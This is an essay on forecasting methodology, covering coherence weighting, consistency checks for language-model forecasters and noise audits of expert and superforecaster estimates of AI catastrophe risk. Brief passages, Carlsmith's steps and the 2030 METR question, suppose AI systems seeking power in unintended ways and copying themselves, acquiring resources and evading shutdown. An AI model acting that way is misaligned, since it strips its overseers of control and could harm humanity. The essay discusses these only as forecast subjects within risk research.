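The size of a person's inconsistencies might still indicate how far to trust their estimates. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea on general-knowledge questions, and *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data. For each of 60 topics, 58 psychology students gave the probability that each of four linked statements was true. For the moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man to walk on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

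Collins and colleagues measured inconsistency as the distance from a student's answers to the nearest set in which the figures for Armstrong and Aldrin add up to the figure for "either". They gave less weight to students with larger distances. The table applies one of their formulas, weight = e^(−10 × distance), to three imaginary students.

| Student | Armstrong | Aldrin | Either | Distance | Weight |
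|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Says 50% to everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Is certain it was Aldrin | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The formula gives almost no weight to the student who is guessing, but it can't distinguish the expert from the student who is confidently wrong. The choice of consistency rule also matters. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes the test that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 100%, and Karvetski and colleagues got more accurate results when they left that test out.

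Collins and colleagues repaired everyone's answers before comparing weighted with unweighted averages, so the comparison shows the effect of the weights alone. Weighting reduced the average distance from the truth by 21.4% at best, in simulated panels of 100 with weights so steep that only the most consistent members counted for much. Most of the gain from adding people came from the first ten.

Those results weighted students by their consistency on the same topic. When Collins and colleagues instead used consistency on the other 59 topics, the gains were small, and they nearly vanished for students who had rated linked statements one after another. Consistency seems to have indicated who knew the answer to a particular question more than who had good judgment in general. Weighting also worked better when linked statements were far apart. To stay consistent, a student who is guessing then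 has to remember answers from dozens of questions earlier, while one who knows that Armstrong was first does not.

The largest gains came from tasks in which participants could get the right answer by reasoning consistently from the information given. In experiments with 2,858 people, participants received statistics about two species of turtle and had to work out related probabilities, which followed by Bayes' theorem. Giving more weight to more consistent answers reduced error by up to 38%. Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts the sizes of four invented tribes and twelve clues about a detainee, and asked how likely he was to belong to each tribe. Making the analysts' answers consistent and then averaging them reduced error by 61%. Someone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has no such statistics, so her estimate can follow perfectly from her assumptions and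 still be wrong because the assumptions are wrong.

Forecasts of real events are closer to that problem. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by signs of credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than making them consistent without weights. Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, found that making judgments consistent always improved accuracy. Weighting also helped, but more on the items used to set the weights than on unrelated ones, as in the reanalysis of the students' answers.

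An organiser can also measure consistency before asking any forecasting questions. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire that tests whether people follow rules of probability, such as that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. In three forecasting tournaments with prizes, people with higher scores were more accurate, and these scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait the researchers measured. In an earlier poster on the project, Ho and Budescu (2020) reported a correlation of −0.41 between questionnaire scores and Brier scores (lower is better) among 243 people on a public forecasting site. This correlation accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy, enough to be useful for screening a panel.

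### Scoring language models before questions resolve

Language models suit this kind of research because they can answer thousands of linked questions cheaply. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten checks for scoring models without knowing outcomes. It measures each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In a market with a one-dollar subsidy, a trader betting against the judge who said 5% and 85% would move the prices to 8.8% and 91.2% and make about three cents whatever happened. That profit equals the guaranteed gain in logarithmic score from the repair above. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit reached one cent, which is roughly the profit available when forecasts give two rival parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same election.

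The researchers tested eight models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 they generated from news articles. All the questions had known outcomes, so the researchers could compare each model's consistency violations with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent models were more accurate.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation on platform questions | Correlation on news questions |
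|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, models that did worse on the negation check were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The conditional check predicted accuracy much better, but the comparison covers a small set of models, and better models may be better at both consistency and forecasting. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks together predicted accuracy only a little better than MMLU did.

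Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o mini by making it more consistent. They asked it linked questions, replaced its answers with the trader's corrected prices, and repeated the process up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The researchers point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks, and the check that a forecast equals the weighted average of its conditional forecasts. That forecaster fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

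FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, reports in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that newer AI agents rarely break the basic rules of probability. It therefore looks for forecasts that are logically possible but make no sense together. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts break no rule, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is a 7-in-8 chance that it invades Austria. FutureSearch has a model find and repair such cases, and measures an agent's inconsistency by how many percentage points the repairs move its forecasts.

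FutureSearch compared nine agents on 1,430 questions with known outcomes and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy. The repairs moved the most accurate agent's forecasts by 0.96 points per question and the least accurate agent's by 2.04. They also improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, four of them significantly, though the largest gain was only about 0.003. These results are better evidence than the 2024 correlations that consistency can track accuracy. However, the measure depends on the reviewing model's judgment of which combinations are sensible, as well as on logic, so an agent may look consistent partly because its assumptions match that model's.

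### Where the gains come from in a trained system

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested whether a system could become more consistent and more accurate at once. They started with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, and let it search the web. Its probabilities for an event happening and not happening should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically about 22 points above or below that.

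For each question, the researchers had another model write an average of about six linked questions, such as the negation of the event or a stronger version of it. GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately and explained its reasoning. A smaller model then read the whole group, including the explanations, and revised the forecasts. The researchers trained this smaller model on questions that had already resolved, rewarding accuracy and consistency about equally, and also rewarding it for staying close to the original forecasts.

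Yuan and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,587 later questions, comparing it with simpler methods and with versions that each lacked one component. In the table, negative figures are improvements on the original GPT-5.1 forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Needs past outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | Yes |
| Trained model, without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | Yes |
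| Trained model, shown ten runs of one question instead of linked questions | −8.9% | Yes |
| Trained model, without the written explanations | −2.7% | Yes |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | No |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, shown the linked questions and explanations | −5.8% | No |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | No |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | No |

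The reward for consistency made the forecasts far more consistent but did not improve their accuracy. The model trained without it did slightly better, though the difference was well within chance. Using linked questions instead of repeated runs of a single question also made little difference to accuracy. Training on outcomes and reading the explanations seem to have mattered most. Even the advantage over averaging ten runs could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

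The last row is consistent with Predd and colleagues' theorem, even though the forecasts became perfectly consistent and less accurate. The theorem guarantees only that some consistent set of forecasts beats the original, and GPT-5.1 chose other consistent sets. Moving to the nearest consistent set is guaranteed to improve the total score for a group of linked questions, but the researchers scored only the original question in each group, where the improvement can be modest.

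Yuan and colleagues use an election to illustrate the difficulty. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% and 45%. If the correct probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast, which was correct, worse. The model's explanations may show which number to trust, for instance if one relies on a recent poll and the other on an old one. That would account for the difference the explanations made in the experiment.

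Yuan and colleagues also tried extremizing each forecast by a factor of √3, which Neyman and Roughgarden derived for large panels. This worsened the Brier score by 1.7%.

### Checking how forecasts move

Consistency also applies to the forecasts a person makes over time. A Bayesian starts with probabilities and updates them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that a Bayesian's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as her uncertainty falls. Movement here is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. The uncertainty of a forecast p is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

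Suppose a forecaster says 30% and is waiting for a test result that is equally likely to move her to 50% or 10%. Either way she will move by 20 points, so her expected movement is 0.2² = 0.04. Her uncertainty is now 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Afterwards it will be 0.25 or 0.09, which average 0.17, so the expected fall is also 0.04.

The two quantities match because a Bayesian can't expect her own forecast to rise or fall. If p is today's forecast and q is tomorrow's, the expected value of q is p. The expected movement is then

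expected value of (q − p)² = expected value of q² − p²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − expected value of q(1 − q) = expected value of q² − p²

Suppose someone's forecasts go from 30% to 50%, then to 20%, then back to 30%. The movement is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14, but uncertainty is 0.21 at both ends, so it has not fallen. This looks like overreaction or noise, but it could also come from a Bayesian who received strong evidence for one side and then the other, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal only on average. Someone starting at 30% should expect total movement of up to 0.21 before she learns the outcome, so 0.14 is not remarkable.

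A longer record can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% for an AI catastrophe and swings between 5% and 15% every month for five years. Her movement adds up to about 0.59, but she should have expected at most 0.09, her uncertainty at the start. With an expected total of at most 0.09, the chance of reaching 0.59 or more is at most about 15%, so her swings are probably too large. Unlike most tests, this one can reveal noise on a question that will never resolve. If each of her reports includes fresh random error with variance v, the error adds 2v to her expected movement for every change between reports and nothing to the expected fall in uncertainty.

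An organiser could run the test on any AI risk panel that answers the same questions repeatedly. She would need many questions, because one question gives each forecaster only one sequence of estimates. Recruiting more people to answer a single question would help less than it seems, since they would all be reacting to the same news. The equality holds on average under the forecaster's own probabilities, so a forecaster who starts with a wrong estimate can fail the test even while updating correctly. Someone who says 1% every year passes, because neither the estimate nor its uncertainty changes.

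### Applying the checks to AI catastrophe

The checks can find errors in estimates of AI catastrophe just as they do in election forecasts. Suppose a judge says directly that the risk is 3%. Asked separately, she gives a 40% chance that governments agree on binding limits on AI training by 2035, a 3% risk of catastrophe if they do, and an 18% risk if they don't. Together these imply

0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.12

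so her answers contain two estimates of the same risk, 3% and 12%. At least one of the four numbers must be wrong. The results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that the organiser should return both estimates to her with her written reasons, and not just move them to the nearest consistent values. If she then says that she had forgotten about the case without limits, the 12% deserves more weight. If she says that she made up the 18% to fill in a form, the 3% does.

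Other short-run gains are less likely to carry over to forecasts of catastrophe. The trained model needed hundreds of resolved questions, and there are none for catastrophes. Averaging repeated runs of one model does not require known outcomes, but the runs share that model's errors. Panels of different AI models often share errors too.

The guaranteed gain is also very small when the probabilities are small. A judge who gives 1% to extinction and 98% to survival has in effect given two estimates of the extinction risk, 1% and 2%. Repairing the inconsistency improves the total Brier score by 0.00005, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention might care a lot whether the risk is 1% or 2%.

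Weighting people by consistency could make a panel's estimate worse, because certainty makes it easy to be consistent. Suppose one judge gives 0% to each of three kinds of AI catastrophe and 0% to the total, while another gives 4%, 3% and 2%, but 7% to the total. The second judge's parts add up to 9%, and the nearest consistent total is 7.5%. With that adjustment, the plain average of the two totals is 3.75%. With the steepest exponential weights that Collins and colleagues tried, the second judge counts only 37% as much as the first, and the average falls to 2%. The first judge gains influence by answering zero to everything, which requires no knowledge of AI. In the general-knowledge experiments, confident people were usually right, so favoring them helped.

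FutureSearch is more optimistic. It argues that a set of forecasts can be consistent and wrong only if it describes a coherent world that isn't ours, and that producing such a set takes effort because every forecast must be defensible and all must be wrong in the same direction. It therefore calls consistency the best signal available today of which agents to trust on questions that will not resolve while the agents are still being developed. It would not, however, trust any single number for forecasts a decade ahead. The argument is reasonable for a mixed list of questions about wars, elections and prices, where mistakes on one topic are mostly unrelated to mistakes on another. It is weaker for AI risk, where one mistaken assumption can push every answer in the same direction.

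Paleka and colleagues published 900 questions on general topics such as politics and science, all of which resolve by 2028, along with 3,000 consistency checks built from them. This makes a partial test of the long-range claim possible, because researchers can score models' consistency now and later check whether it predicted accuracy over about four years.

Two people who have each thought carefully about AI can pass every consistency check and still disagree widely about its risk. Suppose one believes there is a 20% chance that AI surpasses humans at most work by 2050, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, while the other puts those figures at 80% and 50%. If neither sees any risk otherwise, their estimates of catastrophe are 1% and 40%. Consistency weighting treats them equally and gives 20.5%, the same as a plain average. The organiser still has to find out why one estimate is forty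 times the other.

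## Surveys and panels on AI risk: how far estimates differ, and why

Published estimates of AI risk differ widely. In a 2023 study, 22 people spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and their final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 55%. Nobody can score these estimates, but researchers can use them in a noise audit and sometimes find out why they differ.

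### How an audit divides up the spread

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide the variation in a noise audit into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. Level noise comes from judges who give higher or lower figures than their colleagues on everything. Pattern noise comes from judges differing over particular cases, as when a judge worries about most risks as much as anyone else but worries more about AI. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's answers to the same question on different days. On AI risk, some of this variation may be information rather than noise.

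Suppose three judges estimate the chances of three catastrophes this century, and the table shows each judge's average over several sittings.

| Judge | AI | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| B | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| C | 4% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Average | 6% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The variance of the three judges' figures is 8 for AI and 2 for each of the other risks, which averages 4. The judges' own averages of 6, 4 and 2 have a variance of 2.67, which is the part due to differences in their overall levels. The remaining 1.33 comes from differences on particular risks. For example, Judge A is generally 2 points above the group, and the group is 2 points higher on AI than on average, so we would expect her to say 8% for AI, but she says 10%. If a judge's answer on any one day also differs from her own average for that risk by about 1 point,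 this adds an occasion variance of 1, for a total of 5.

An auditor can separate level differences from case-specific ones only if the same people estimate several risks. Measuring occasion noise requires them to answer the same question twice within a short time. Few studies of AI risk were designed for these measurements. Estimates of AI risk also vary because researchers word the question differently, whereas the judges in a normal audit all see the same file.

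### One risk in several wordings

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

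Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction in more than one way. The median answer was 5% when they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It was 10% when they asked for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because it excludes catastrophes with any other cause.

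Averaging doesn't remove the effect of question wording, because a wording affects everyone who reads it and so produces a shared error. Surveying ten times as many researchers would give a more precise figure for each wording but would not narrow the gap between them. Grace and colleagues could see the effect only because they asked the question in two ways. Most surveys use one wording, so the effect doesn't show up in the spread of answers.

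The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. The team behind the 2022 tournament also surveyed the public, asking some people to give extinction probabilities as percentages and others as odds, such as 1 in 1,000. According to one reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the estimates given as odds were six orders of magnitude lower. That difference would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the whole team.

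The reader's explanation is that many people want to say "possible, but extremely unlikely". On a percentage scale they write 1%, because the percentages they see in daily life are mostly between 5 and 95. When asked for odds, they write something like 1 in a million, as they would for a lottery. Other commenters suspected that the examples of rare events shown to participants had lowered the estimates, and suggested experiments to tell the two explanations apart.

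Noise reduction helps little here. If the same person answers 5% in one format and 1 in 20 million in the other, the mean of her two answers is 2.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 20,000. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the reader pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter a great deal. If switching to odds divided the experts' figures by 100, a 3% risk of extinction would become 0.03%.

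Researchers can also misread their own question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In an early wave, it asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually judge AI progress by 2030 to have been slow, moderate or rapid, and it reported the answers as though they were probabilities. But a panelist certain that progress would fall on the border between slow and moderate would predict an even split between the two. Readers noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected its report and the post that launched the panel, *Introducing LEAP*.

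Respondents may also read a question the same way but disagree about what the answer means. In a later wave, the panel forecast when AI systems would beat a benchmark based on superforecasters' accuracy in 2024. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the superforecasters' written reasons, and many who gave early dates thought that the benchmark favoured AI and that beating it would mean little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this reading, but the quotations support it. An auditor who saw only the dates would instead conclude that superforecasters were the most impressed by AI.

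Some differences between answers to differently worded questions are legitimate. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Someone who is asked how confident she is that a star will come up could reasonably answer 1/6, because she knows of only one star. If she is asked whether a star could come up, she might answer 4/6, counting the three possible stars as well. Two people with the same evidence about AI could differ in the same way if one reports the risk that the evidence establishes and the other reports the risk that it does not rule out.

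### Breaking the question into steps

A researcher can get past some of these problems by asking for a chain of smaller estimates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists his first four steps:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that can plan and act strategically (65%).
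2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power with very large effects, such as a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives about 14%. Two further steps, ending in all of humanity permanently losing power, lower the probability to about 5%.

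Open Philanthropy then asked reviewers for their own figures. Their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, even though they had all read the same long report and answered the same questions in the same order. An auditor can still use the steps to see where the reviewers disagree. Two people who end at 1% and 50%, for example, may agree about the technology and disagree only about whether people will notice and correct the problem in time.

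Multiplying the probabilities of each step also magnifies small differences between judges. A judge who gives 60% to each of six steps ends at 4.7%, and one who gives 40% to each ends at 0.4%. The totals differ by a factor of eleven, though the 20-point gap on each step could reflect only how the two judges use the middle of the scale.

The same person can give very different answers depending on the method. One of the 22 people in the 2023 study first estimated the risk directly at 0.2%, then worked through Carlsmith's questions and got about a hundredth of that. He explained that he had been "hedging up", partly because the date was so distant and partly because he disliked forecasting zero. He lowered his direct estimate to 0.1%, still about fifty times his stepwise answer. If many sceptics hedge this way, their published medians are higher than their reasoning supports. But a long chain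 of steps can also make a risk look too small by leaving out other routes to the same disaster.

### The 2022 tournament

The best data on how judges differ across several risks come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they revised their forecasts after reading another team's arguments.

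| Event caused by AI | By | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The auditor has to choose a scale before she can compare these gaps. The gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI shrinks from a factor of 200 for 2030 to a factor of 8 for 2100, but grows from 0.02 percentage points to 2.6. The scale also affects whether AI looks like a special case. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. But the superforecasters' median for extinction by nuclear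 war was 0.074%, and the nuclear experts' was 0.55%, by a reader's reckoning. That is a factor of 7, nearly the same as for AI. In ratios, experts seem to give seven or eight times the superforecasters' figure whatever the subject, which looks like a general difference in level rather than a particular disagreement about AI.

Individual forecasts also suggest a difference in level, since participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological risks too. They may simply have a habit of writing larger numbers, which would be noise. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger suggests instead that people may hold different beliefs about how fragile the world is. Those beliefs could be right or wrong, and they might carry information. The correlation between risks doesn't distinguish the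 two explanations.

In a survey after the tournament, the organisers told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour completely, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so most of their disagreement about AI risk must be about what happens after such AI arrives.

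Some participants later blamed the format for how few people had changed their minds. One doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects, and another said he had forgotten his own reasoning by the time he got feedback. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who took part were also not a random sample, and about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The difference between the medians therefore partly reflects whom the organisers recruited.

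### Eight weeks of organised argument

The tournament's participants may have failed to agree because they never really engaged with each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested whether better arguments and more time would bring the two sides together. In April and May 2023 the researchers ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and eleven concerned participants, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

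The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. They read background material, debated online and met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarise each other's views.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
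|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |

Even the small convergence in estimates was mostly not a response to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began.

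The groups seem to have understood each other. In a final survey, each was asked for the other side's best arguments, and the answers largely matched what the other side had written. Rosenberg and colleagues also checked 647 sets of linked forecasts and dropped only 13, six because they were impossible and seven because they implied an implausible 0% or 100%, so inconsistency cannot explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

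Of the available evidence, the explanations for individual changes come closest to measuring occasion noise. One sceptic doubled his forecast because most of the others were above him. Another raised his from 0.000001% to 0.0001% in two steps, the second made "with frankly very little in the way of logic". A third had mistyped one in a million as one in ten million. A fourth lowered his estimate to match calculations he had made for another question. These people were conscientious, but their figures still moved, in one case by a factor of a hundred, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Nearly all of these changes involved very small probabilities, so they hardly affected the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

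### Noise to average away, or rival models of the world

Such a stable disagreement could mean that both groups are making rough guesses about something nobody can know. If so, the estimates contain a lot of noise, and an organiser should average them and ignore which group each came from. The sceptics' final figures alone differ by a factor of 20,000, which is hard to explain by differences in evidence because they had all read the same material. The variance of all 22 final estimates is about 1.9 on the probit scale. Under the assumptions of the BIN model, information alone can't produce a variance much above 1. But that limit applies to a panel of ordinary judges, and Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen these participants because they disagreed.

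The other reading is that each group has its own model of how the world works. About 70% of the variance on the probit scale lies between the groups and 30% within them, which supports this reading, though the recruitment guaranteed a good part of that split. The answers to questions on which nobody had been recruited to disagree are stronger evidence. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned.

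The participants also estimated when, if ever, AI would cause at least one of three outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in the typical person's well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When the bad outcome happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

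The medians come from separate questions, so they need not add up to 100%. The groups nearly agree that AI is dangerous over a thousand years, but they disagree about how soon the harm will come and whether it will kill nearly everyone. Random error would not produce this pattern. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fate of other species after humans arrived and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

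The evidence favours explaining the distance between the groups by their different models of the world, and much of the scatter among the sceptics by noise. That does not make either model true, and people can hold a worldview for reasons unrelated to evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics seemed more conscientious, and that some early reviewers suspected the concerned group of being more open to new experience. If temperament determines which model a person finds convincing, the difference between the models is noise in the strict sense, however well each side argues.

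Readers of the two studies drew opposite conclusions about whom to believe. One argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual presumption against complicated arguments about the future. Another replied that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, which had both done very well in a public contest, gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster, though he admitted that the sample was tiny.

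### What an average of the two groups means

The averaging rule matters more here than it did for the five-judge panel. The table combines the final estimates, first using only the two medians and then using all 22 people.

| Rule | The two medians, 20% and 0.12% | All 22 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Median | 10.1% | 2.2% |

Almost nobody holds intermediate views. A result of 10% is half the concerned group's median and more than eighty times the sceptics' median. The pooled median of 2.2% falls in the narrow gap between the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group, so those two people's estimates determine it.

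The mean has a sensible interpretation. If a government thinks each group is equally likely to have the right model, it should act on a probability of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, or about 10%, without having to believe in an intermediate world where the danger is moderate. But the equal weights came from the researchers' decision to recruit eleven people for each group. If the government thought the sceptics nine times as likely to be right, the probability would be 2.1%. The geometric mean of odds has no such interpretation, and is better suited to a panel whose members make noisy estimates of one quantity than to two camps with different theories.

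The organiser can also test the groups by treating them as rival models. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic put this at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. If it happens, someone who began with even odds between the two models should move to 25 to 1 in favour of the concerned. If it doesn't, she should move only to 99 to 75 in favour of the sceptics, or about 57%.

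The participants expected to change their estimates very little. The researchers calculated that, for a typical pair, the answer would shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that would come from the concerned participants becoming less worried if the event didn't happen. The sceptics would raise their median tenfold, to 1%, if it did, but they thought it so unlikely that this added little to the expected change. Arithmetic also limits how far sceptics can expect to move, because someone at 0.1% can't consistently give themselves more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1%.

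### An audit that researchers could run now

A panel that answers repeatedly is better suited to an audit than a single survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that the design of the LEAP panel may help separate changes of mind from noise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP first repeated a question in its eighth wave, almost a year after asking it in the summer of 2025. Panelists could have learned a lot in that time, so a changed answer doesn't show how much their answers would have varied from one week to the next.

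In the ninth wave (May and June 2026), panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The table gives the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) beside those of the tournament's AI experts.

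| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, no assumption | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The 2022 experts were not told to assume anything about AI progress, yet they gave a higher figure for 2100 than the 2026 experts, who were told to assume rapid progress. AI experts may have become less worried despite four years of fast progress, or the 2022 group may have been unusual, since it had about 30 members and many were already worried about AI. The wording of the questions also differed slightly, and an auditor can't tell how much each of these explanations contributes.

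With a standing panel she could find out. The following design would take a few weeks and needs no outcomes:

1. Each panelist estimates several risks, including AI, and several benefits.
2. The auditor assigns half the panel at random to answer in percentages and half in odds.
3. Two weeks later, the panelists answer again without seeing their first answers. Half of each group keep the same format and half switch.
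4. Panelists also record anything they have learned since the first round, and answer a stepwise version of the AI question.

Asking forecasters to estimate benefits as well as risks would help separate two explanations for high risk figures. Forecasters who habitually give large numbers should do so for both, while those who think the world is fragile should do so only for harms. LEAP already has some of this data. Its tenth wave covered benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a possible ten-year jump in life expectancy if progress is rapid.

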